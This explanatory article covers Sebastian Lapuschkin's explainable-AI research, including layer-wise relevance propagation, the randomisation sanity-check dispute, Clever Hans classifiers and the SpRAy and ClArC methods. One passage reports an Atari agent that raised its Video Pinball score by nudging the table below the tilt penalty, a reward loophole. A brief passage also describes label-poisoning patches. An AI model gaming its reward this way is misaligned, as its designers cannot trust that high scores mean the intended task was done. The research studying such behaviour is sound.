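# Sebastian Lapuschkin: Career and Work in Explainable AI

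## Who is Sebastian Lapuschkin, and how did he come to lead explainable AI research at Fraunhofer HHI?

Sebastian Lapuschkin is a German computer scientist who works on explainable AI (XAI), research on methods that show why an AI model gives a particular output. He and Wojciech Samek head the Explainable Artificial Intelligence group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. He is known mainly for two papers on which he is first author. The 2015 paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a neural network's output score backwards through its layers until every input feature has a share of it. In the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors applied LRP to whole datasets and found image classifiers that gave right answers for reasons unrelated to the task. They called such models "Clever Hans" predictors.

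### Classifiers, black boxes and heatmaps

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. In the simplest case, it takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one number, which is above zero for "cat" and below zero for "no cat". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the answers are correct most of the time.

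Researchers call the network a black box, even though an engineer can inspect every number in that calculation, because each neuron applies a non-linear function. In a linear model, the score is a sum, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so the first pixel's contribution is w₁x₁. With many layers of non-linear functions between pixel and score, the effect of one pixel can depend on the values of the others, and no single weight is enough to determine its contribution. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) attributed the lack of interpretability to this non-linearity in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP. They also pointed out that a yes or no is sometimes of little use to an expert, who may want to know where in the image something occurs or how it is structured.

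Lapuschkin's early work meets that need with attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Colouring each pixel of an image by its score produces a heatmap. In the 2015 paper's convention, a positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it. *Wojciech Samek*, the Fraunhofer HHI page about Lapuschkin's co-head, gives the example of a network that classified a photograph as "rooster". LRP traced the decision to the bird's red comb and wattle.

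Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, which means that a researcher computes them from a finished model without changing it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a review that Lapuschkin co-wrote, is mainly about these explanations. LRP is practical because it works on a network that somebody else trained and needs no training labels for individual pixels. However, a heatmap covers only a single prediction, and the person looking at it still has to decide what the coloured region means.

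Explainable AI was attracting public money at about the time Lapuschkin entered the field. In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme to help users understand AI systems better and control them more effectively, according to Fraunhofer HHI's July 2025 article *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*.

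### From TU Berlin to Fraunhofer

Lapuschkin studied computer science at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) from 2007 to 2013, earning his bachelor's and master's degrees there with a focus on software engineering and machine learning. These dates come from the biography in *Accessing the Hidden Space with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Universität Bremen's notice for a talk he gave in Bremen in June 2023. His first entry in the computer science bibliography dblp is a 2014 paper with Guido Schwenk on detecting anomalies in cloud applications, not on explainable AI. Until about 2016 he published as Sebastian Bach, which is why other researchers cite the LRP paper as "Bach et al."

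He was at HHI by the summer of 2015. The LRP paper, published in *PLoS ONE* on 10 July 2015, lists him as first author under the name Bach. It gives his affiliations as the machine learning groups at HHI and TU Berlin, with an HHI address for correspondence. By November 2016, he appeared as Lapuschkin, with HHI as his only affiliation, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016).

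Lapuschkin had been at Fraunhofer for about three years when TU Berlin awarded him his doctorate in 2018. This arrangement is common in Germany, where Fraunhofer institutes do research but do not grant degrees. It also meant he worked on explanations inside an organisation with an interest in applications. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the parent body, ran 72 institutes in 2020 and earned about 70 percent of its contract research income from industry and publicly funded projects.

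The thesis is titled *Opening the machine learning black box with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. dblp's *Sebastian Lapuschkin* dates it to 2019, a year after the degree and presumably the year it was published. By then he had been first author of several papers on the same theme, including a 2016 description of free LRP software, a 2016 comparison of neural networks with an older type of image classifier, and a 2017 study of networks that estimate age and gender from faces.

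### Two prizes and a large claim

TU Berlin passed Lapuschkin's thesis with distinction. In February 2020, when he was a postdoctoral researcher at HHI, he received a Hugo Geiger Prize for it. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft and the state of Bavaria give this prize each year for application-oriented doctoral work done in close cooperation with a Fraunhofer institute. He was one of three winners that year, and the prizes were worth 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 euros.

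Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's announcement, *Fraunhofer und Freistaat Bayern ehren Nachwuchswissenschaftler* (2020), gives the grade as summa cum laude and describes two results: LRP, which explains individual decisions, and a framework for systematically analysing the general behaviours and prediction strategies that AI systems have learned, which is also the theme of the 2019 paper. Fraunhofer also made the much stronger claim that, with this method, Lapuschkin had essentially removed the technical, ethical and legal restrictions on modern AI approaches and had opened new fields of application to powerful AI with previously unachievable transparency.

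This claim is too strong, and it came from a research organisation praising its own prizewinner. A heatmap can give a doctor or an auditor evidence about one decision, but it cannot show whether the decision was fair or whether the law permits a machine to make it. The abstract of Lapuschkin's own Bremen talk, three years later, is far more modest, describing most current XAI approaches as giving only partial insights and leaving the user to interpret the model's reasoning.

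Lapuschkin's second prize, which he shared, came in January 2021, when the journal *Pattern Recognition* gave its Best Paper Award for 2020 to a 2017 paper on "deep Taylor decomposition", a mathematical framework closely related to LRP. The journal gives this award every two years for influence on the field. Samek, quoted by Fraunhofer HHI (2021), said the paper had been cited 557 times by that month. Grégoire Montavon was the first author, with Lapuschkin, Alexander Binder, Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller as co-authors.

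### The Berlin collaborators

These five researchers also wrote the LRP paper, together with Frederick Klauschen of the Charité hospital in Berlin. Most of the five have a tie to TU Berlin's machine learning group. Müller heads that group and co-directs the university's Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). Samek received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 2014 and is now a professor there and head of the Artificial Intelligence department at HHI. Montavon was at TU Berlin when the LRP paper appeared and was still there when the group won the journal's award.

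Binder, who has moved the most, finished his doctorate under Müller in 2013. According to OvGU Magdeburg's *Vita*, he then worked at the Singapore University of Technology and Design from 2015 to 2020, at the University of Oslo in 2021 and at the Singapore Institute of Technology until March 2024, and has held the chair of computer vision in Magdeburg since April 2024. Binder kept publishing with Lapuschkin throughout his years in Singapore and Oslo.

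Lapuschkin's publication list on the Fraunhofer HHI website has 23 journal papers up to 2023. Samek co-authored 22 of them, Müller 13, Binder nine and Montavon seven. The one paper without Samek is a 2021 study of how people's muscle activation patterns differ. Five of the papers are by all five researchers, including the two that established Lapuschkin's reputation. The last of these five was the 2019 Clever Hans paper, but the group also wrote a 2023 conference paper together on how to test explanation methods.

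Because so many of the papers are joint work, outside readers can easily give one person too much or too little credit, and the institutions have done both. In its 2020 prize announcement, Fraunhofer credited LRP to Lapuschkin and mentioned no co-authors. In 2025, Fraunhofer HHI credited a team under Müller and Samek and did not name him. The LRP paper marks Bach and Binder as equal contributors.

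### Head of the group

Lapuschkin was head of the XAI group by June 2023, the date of the Bremen notice. He had the same title in BIFOLD's October 2023 announcement of a new method from the group, *AI – finally explainable to humans*. He was probably appointed after February 2021, because HHI's notice about the journal award that month identified Samek as head of department but Lapuschkin only as a researcher. A press notice is thin evidence for this, however.

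Lapuschkin shares the post with Wojciech Samek. In March 2026, Fraunhofer HHI's team page listed both men as head of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence group, and Samek also as head of the Artificial Intelligence department, which includes the group. BIFOLD's profile of Samek as a fellow, *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*, lists both of his posts as joint ones.

The group is fairly large. Fraunhofer HHI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page lists 26 people besides the two heads. HHI describes the group's main task as developing methods for understanding and visualising the predictions of AI models, and presents LRP as the group's central achievement.

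Lapuschkin's role in the research has changed along with his post, as the order of names on his papers shows. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is by custom the senior researcher who guided it. The dblp list of his papers, which runs to mid-2024, has none with him as first author after 2019. He is last author of ten of the 27 journal and conference papers listed from 2020 onwards. One of the ten is the 2023 paper on concept relevance propagation (CRP), whose first author is Reduan Achtibat. CRP extends LRP to show which recognisable patterns, such as stripes or fur, a model used in a prediction and where they lie in the input. Maximilian Dreyer and Frederik Pahde are each first author of two more of the ten. Achtibat, Dreyer and Pahde were all still members of the group in March 2026.

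## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and how well does it explain a prediction?

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature's relevance is its share of the network's output score. If a classifier returns a score of 5 for "cat", the relevances of all the pixels add up to 5 or close to it.

Earlier heatmaps mostly came from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In 2016, Samek and colleagues used a linear classifier to illustrate how this differs from the pixel's contribution to the score. Pixel p contributes x_p w_p, but the gradient approach gives w_p², which does not depend on the pixel's value. A pixel with value zero contributes nothing and so has no relevance, although its gradient may be large.

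### The propagation rules

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass and stores the activation of every neuron. The score of the class in question becomes the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. A neuron that fed several others adds up the relevance it receives from them. This repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

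Total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. In their review, Samek and colleagues compare this conservation principle to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. Conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that splits a linear classifier's score according to the absolute size of each term. The total is right, but every feature gets the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against it. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, and left the choice of rule to the user.

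The basic rule is:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j

Here a_i is the activation of lower neuron i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to upper neuron j, and R_j is the relevance that j already has. The fraction is i's share of the total input to j.

This rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 10 and −9.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the two shares are 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, or subtracting it if the denominator is negative, but some relevance then disappears at every layer. In the 2015 experiments, a large ε also gave coarser heatmaps with less negative evidence.

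The alpha-beta rule keeps shares bounded in a different way, by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (a_k w_kj)⁺ − β · (a_i w_ij)⁻ / Σ_k (a_k w_kj)⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. The 2015 paper writes β with the opposite sign, so that α + β = 1. The user can choose how much negative evidence counts. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with both kinds of input passes down one unit of negative relevance for every two units of positive relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule leaves out negative contributions.

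### A worked example

A small example network has two inputs, with values 1 and 2, and two hidden neurons that replace any negative sum with zero (ReLU units). The first hidden neuron has weights (1, 1) and the value 1 + 2 = 3. The second has weights (2, −0.5) and the value 2 − 1 = 1. The output weights are 1 and 2, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

In the backward pass, the hidden neurons' relevances are their contributions to the output, 3 and 2, under both the basic rule and the α = 1, β = 0 rule. The first hidden neuron received 1 and 2 from the inputs, so it passes 1 and 2 back to them. The rules differ at the second hidden neuron, which received 2 from the first input and −1 from the second. The basic rule divides each contribution by their sum, 1, and multiplies by the neuron's relevance, 2, which gives 4 and −2. The α = 1, β = 0 rule drops the negative contribution and gives the entire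 relevance of 2 to the first input.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |

The basic and alpha-beta rules both conserve the total, yet they disagree about whether the second input mattered at all. (An ε of 1 is far too large for such a small network, but it makes the leak easy to see.)

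Setting each input to zero in turn does not show which rule is right. With the second input at zero, the output is still 5, which matches the basic rule's figure of 0. With the first input at zero, the output falls from 5 to 2, a drop of 3, which matches the alpha-beta rule's figure. An LRP heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker states which rule was used.

### The 2015 paper

Bach and colleagues tried LRP on neural networks and on bag-of-words models, an older type of image classifier that describes a picture by how closely its small patches match a fixed visual vocabulary.

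They trained a bag-of-words model on synthetic images to tell whether a picture contained a polygon. The heatmaps were positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere, although the training labels didn't say where the shapes were. The results were less clear on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, a standard image collection. Blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane", while the plane's tail consistently counted against it. The "cat" model responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture.

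Handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset allowed a more exact check. The empty space at the top of a "4" was strong evidence for "4", because a closed loop there would make it a "9", so the researchers rejected scoring a heatmap by how well it covers the object. Instead, they inverted pixels in order of relevance and tracked the predictions of a network with 99.2 percent accuracy. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they started with the most relevant pixels and very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Inverting the most relevant pixels of a "3" turned it into an "8". The researchers acknowledged that digits slightly favour the method, since people and classifiers probably read them in similar ways.

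The last experiment used a network that others had trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. For a tabby cat, LRP assigned relevance to the fur and to the road beneath, which had a similar colour and texture. A busy wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance, which suggests that LRP does more than trace edges. The heatmaps for toilet paper were uninformative, but the network had barely recognised the toilet paper. These selected pictures show what LRP can do, but only the digit experiment measured its performance.

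The journal version, with the running title *Pixel-Wise Explanations of Non-Linear Whole Image Classifier Decisions* (2015), lists each author's contributions. Lapuschkin, Binder, Montavon and Samek conceived the theoretical framework, and the first three performed the experiments. Lapuschkin and Montavon wrote the code for the digits, Lapuschkin and Binder wrote the code for the bag-of-words models, and Binder alone wrote the ImageNet code. All six authors helped design the experiments and write the paper.

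None of the institutional accounts matches this well. Fraunhofer's 2020 prize announcement left out three people who worked on the theory, and Fraunhofer HHI's 2025 account left out all three who ran the experiments. A third account, Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, credits the institute's group and collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo. Binder later worked in Oslo, but the paper's affiliations include Singapore and not Oslo.

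### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether anything beyond intuition justified dividing relevance in proportion to contributions. Montavon and four co-authors gave an answer in 2017 in *Explaining Nonlinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, which later won the *Pattern Recognition* award.

A Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near a reference point by a sum with one term per input. Each term is the function's slope in that input multiplied by the input's distance from the reference point. If the function is zero at the reference point, the terms can serve as the inputs' contributions to the output. Samek and colleagues explain in their review that this works badly for a whole deep network, because the gradient can vary almost like white noise and the nearest reference point may be an image that looks identical to the original.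 Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time and chains the results.

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) set out the derivation for the simplest case. They assume that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its value, expand that value around an input of zero, and require that relevance be conserved. The result is the epsilon rule, or the basic rule if ε is zero.

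Different reference points lead to different rules. The second hidden neuron in the worked example computes 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is 1 for the inputs (1, 2). With (0, 0) as the reference point, the Taylor terms are 2 and −1, as in the basic rule. The neuron's value is also zero at (0.5, 2). With that reference point, the terms are 1 and 0, so the first input gets all the relevance, as in the α = 1, β = 0 rule. The theory shows what each rule assumes, but someone still has to choose the reference point.

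### Testing heatmaps by damaging the image

The 2015 paper also left open how to judge a heatmap other than by eye. In 2017, Samek, Binder, Montavon, Lapuschkin and Müller extended pixel flipping to photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. Their test, region perturbation, replaces regions of an image with random values one after another, starting with the most relevant according to the heatmap. The faster the class score falls, the better the heatmap shows what the network used. On three large photograph collections, LRP did better than gradient heatmaps and deconvolution, another method that works backwards through the network.

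A known weakness of the test is that the score may fall simply because a photograph with patches of noise is unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged images, but this takes a lot of computation. Researchers can now run many such tests with Quantus, an open-source toolkit that Anna Hedström, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed for evaluating explanations.

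### The randomisation dispute

The most serious criticism of LRP grew out of a different test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. Heatmaps from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly did. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some popular heatmaps.

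The original test did not include LRP. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied it to LRP and found that the α = 1, β = 0 rule fails. They also left the network intact and compared explanations for different classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Across 200 ImageNet images, the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class had a similarity close to 1, where 1 means identical. Methods without the problem scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

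Sixt and colleagues proved why this happens. In the worked example, the α = 1, β = 0 rule splits the first hidden neuron's relevance between the inputs as ⅓ and ⅔, and the second's as 1 and 0. Neither split contains a negative number. If the network had another layer on top, the rule could only mix these two splits, so the result would lie between them. Every further layer narrows the range. In a deep network, nearly all starting points lead to the same heatmap, and the upper layers, which decide between cat and dog, affect only its overall strength.

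The basic rule avoids this problem because it keeps negative shares. On ReLU networks without bias terms, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. In the worked example, the gradient is (5, 0), and multiplying it by the inputs (1, 2) gives (5, 0), which matches the rule's result. The rule therefore also inherits the gradient's noise. A 2019 paper by Kohlbrenner, Lapuschkin and others recommended a compromise that uses the basic rule in the upper, fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the layers below. When Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a widely used image network, the heatmaps responded to randomisation, but mainly by growing stronger or weaker in places. On the deeper ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

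Lapuschkin and four of his LRP co-authors replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), presented at the CVPR conference in 2023. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation do poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat gradient methods when the experimenter blurs the most relevant regions and measures the drop in score. They gave two reasons for this contradiction.

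One problem is that the test favors noisy heatmaps. Its usual similarity measure is lowest when two heatmaps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, which improves their scores.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake relevant. Strong activations tend to stay important too. By the paper's formula, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more under random weights. In ResNets, shortcut connections carry signals past the randomised layer, and the class scores remain correlated. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same.

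Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect on a heatmap, but object to using it to rank methods. Their objection is fair and has some outside support. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on images they built from several objects. Still, the reply comes from LRP's inventors and relies on a type of test that they helped to develop and concede is imperfect. It also does little to answer the cat and dog result, which did not involve randomisation. The α = 1, β = 0 rule alone is not a reliable way to find out why a network chose one class over another.

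### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has narrowed but continues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats insensitivity to the weights as a puzzle. It proposes that heatmaps from this family of methods show which input information the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists failed sanity checks as a typical risk of methods that modify backpropagation, though its example is Guided Backpropagation. It traces many such failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, which for LRP would include the choice of rule.

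Practical obstacles may have limited the use of LRP more than the criticism did. Lee and Millan Arias point out that comparative studies often leave it out because each new type of network has needed its own rules and code. Their software instead defines rules for 47 elementary operations, so it can handle many architectures. On VGG-16 it scored 1.77 in a perturbation test, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library.

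The theory is also still developing. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, including Montavon and Müller, extend relevance from single neurons to any set of neurons across several layers. They fix total relevance at 1 so values from different layers are comparable, and they still cite deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical justification for LRP.

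## How did he and his colleagues show that a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons?

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out its answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reading the questioner's body language. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when it could not.

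Clever Hans classifiers, named after the horse, rely on a spurious correlation, a link in the training data between a class and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Testing often fails to reveal the fault, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlation. The best-known example from Lapuschkin and his colleagues also involves horses.

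### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2016, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, a refined relative of the bag-of-words models in the LRP paper. It measures how a picture's patches differ on average from a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns, first for the whole picture and then for seven sections of it (three strips and four quarters). A linear model turns these measurements into a score. The second was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, which the team trained further on PASCAL VOC pictures.

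The team reported average precision, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank the test pictures. For "horse", it is 100 percent if every picture with a horse gets a higher horse score than every picture without one.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
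| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The two models scored about one point apart on horses, but LRP heatmaps revealed a difference that the scores did not. The network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher model's lay almost entirely in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets, had such a tag, and they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

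When the team then erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction barely changed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) added the reverse test in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (*Nature Communications*). The Fisher model had correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but when they pasted the tag onto the picture, the model classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they do not depend on LRP being right.

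These examples also involve only a few pictures. A broader check in the 2019 paper's supplement compared horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher model found a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. The tag cannot account for the Fisher model's whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and a model that recognised only the tagged ones could not have reached 80 percent. The paper's warning that the Fisher model would probably fail to detect horses in the real world therefore depends partly on what else the model had learned.

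Boats gave a similar result. The Fisher model relied on the water in the lower part of the picture, and boats that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on dry land as "aeroplane", while for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. To measure this across all classes, the team divided the average positive relevance outside the box that marks an object by the average inside it. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher model, and highest for boats and aeroplanes. The team attributed this to the small training set and the division of the picture into sections, which makes it easy to learn that something in one part of the frame matters. The network had the advantage of a much larger and more varied training set.

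### SpRAy, step by step

People found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large dataset. For the 2019 paper the team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.
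3. Link each heatmap to the heatmaps most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to estimate how many distinct groups there are.
5. Inspect the pictures and heatmaps in each group.

The fourth step uses the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where W is a table with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. These eigenvalues describe how the heatmaps are connected, and the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.

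Take four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump after the second still gives away the two groups. This jump is the eigengap. (The paper used a normalised form of L, so that classes with different numbers of pictures are comparable.)

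The eigenvalues for the Fisher model's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. For the network's heatmaps and for the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first, which means each set formed one connected group. The clusters therefore reflected how the Fisher model worked and were not obvious from the pictures. The four clusters were horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The hurdles help explain how the model recognised horses in pictures without a tag.

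### A fault that nobody had seen

Rediscovering the tag was an easy test, because the team already knew about it. The more convincing result came from the deep network, which the earlier paper had presented as the model that relies on the object itself. The eigenvalues computed from its "aeroplane" heatmaps had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

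The team had caused this themselves when preparing the data. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others by copying the border pixels outwards. In pictures of planes in flight, this produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to count as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

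They tested the explanation by filling the border in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it much less than random colours did. On pictures without an aeroplane, adding bands in a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network therefore relied partly on the border, but most of its relevance for "aeroplane" still lay on the plane.

### Pinball without flippers

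Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that see the screen of an Atari video game, choose moves and learn by trial and error which moves raise the score. In *Video Pinball* the trained network scored better than people do, yet it never used the flippers. Instead, it steered the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It sent the ball through one switch exactly four times, which earns an extra ball, and then through another for as long as it could. The heatmaps showed relevance on the ball and the switches and none on the flippers.

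In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, the team followed six networks through 200 rounds of training and compared each object's relevance per pixel with the average for the whole screen. Relevance rose first on the ball and a little later on the paddle. After about 40 rounds it began to rise on the edges of the wall, where the networks were learning to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball along the top. Gradient heatmaps of the same networks never highlighted the tunnel. Even a fully trained network got stuck if it lost a ball late in the game with the paddle far to one side. It kept pressing "right" and never launched the next ball unless the program inserted a random move.

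These heatmaps came from the α = 1, β = 0 rule, which can hide why a network scored one output higher than another. But the heatmaps changed during training, and the recorded games confirm the nudging and the tunnels.

The pinball case also differs from the horse case because no misleading feature had slipped into the data, and the network did what the score rewarded. Lapuschkin and his colleagues called the nudging a rational way to raise the score but listed it as exploiting a loophole, while they praised the tunnel as strategy. Both behaviors raise the score within the rules of the program, but only the tunnel fits what people expect of a fair player.

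### A person still has to judge

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) applied SpRAy on a much larger scale, to ImageNet. Lapuschkin was the last author, and the final version appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2022. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to read the eigenvalues of each, so the team ranked the classes by a score for how cleanly their clusters separate.

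They found that in VGG-16 a watermark counted towards "garbage truck", Chinese characters towards "carton" and mannequin heads towards "stole", a kind of shawl. To check SpRAy's ranking, they examined 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a suspicious feature. In the other two sets the order was close to chance, and some classes with very low scores also had faults, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a class has none.

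A high score does not prove a fault either. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third was suspect, because the network was responding to bare male chests. The authors concluded that "human judgement is still required for a final decision", and they checked their ranking against labels based on their own subjective judgements. This reliance on human judgement limits the method in fields such as medicine, where an outsider may not know whether a mark on a scan is a sign of disease or was left by the scanner.

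Anders and colleagues also tested whether they could find unusual pictures from the network's internal activations, without using heatmaps. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, another image collection. A method that searches the activations for outliers did no better than chance at finding the altered pictures. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "airplane", as an attacker might, the same method found them perfectly. A Clever Hans feature is harder to detect because it appears on genuine examples of the class, as the tag did on pictures of real horses.

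### Removing the fault

Deleting the affected pictures and training again can repair the classifier, but this also discards good examples, and retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). An artefact is the unwanted feature, such as a tag or a border.

Both methods can start by locating the artefact inside the network. SpRAy supplies two sets of pictures, one with the artefact and one without. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations at a chosen layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector v that points in the direction the activations move when the artefact is present.

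Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) suppresses that direction without any retraining. It replaces the activations x with

x′ = x − v(vᵀ(x − z)),

where z is the average activation for clean pictures. Suppose a layer has two neurons with values 3 and 5, the artefact affects only the first, and the first neuron's clean average is 1. The new values are 1 and 5. In a real network v involves many neurons, but the principle is the same: the artefact's part goes back to its normal level and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. The method assumes that nothing useful lies along v.

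Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead adds the artefact to examples of every class and continues training, so that the artefact no longer helps the classifier tell the classes apart.

The cleanest test of A-ClArC used handwritten digits. The team coloured 20 percent of the images of one digit and trained a network, then repeated this with other digits. The networks all scored about 99 percent when the same share of test images was coloured. When every test image was coloured, some networks fell to about 10 percent because they gave the same answer every time. After the team applied A-ClArC, scores on fully coloured images came close to normal.

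Results on ImageNet were mixed. When the researchers pasted the jigsaw pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle" onto every test picture, the accuracy of an uncorrected network collapsed, while A-ClArC restored it to about 50 percent. The correction made hardly any difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had done little harm to begin with. Working on activations was more effective than working on pixels, and the best layer depended on the artefact. Simple patterns were easiest to remove at the input, and mannequin heads deep inside the network.

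To test P-ClArC, the team added the mannequin-head direction to the activations of every test picture. At one layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC restored them to 0.87 and 0.11. This overstates the method's success, because it was removing the same vector that the team had just added. The team acknowledged this and used heatmaps to check that the vector represented the mannequin heads, which it mostly did. Heatmaps also showed that A-ClArC failed on "ocarina" (a small wind instrument), where relevance stayed on parts of a coloured pattern. The team also applied P-ClArC to photographs of skin lesions, where the artefact was coloured plasters, and to a network that predicted gender from faces, where the artefact was shirt collars.

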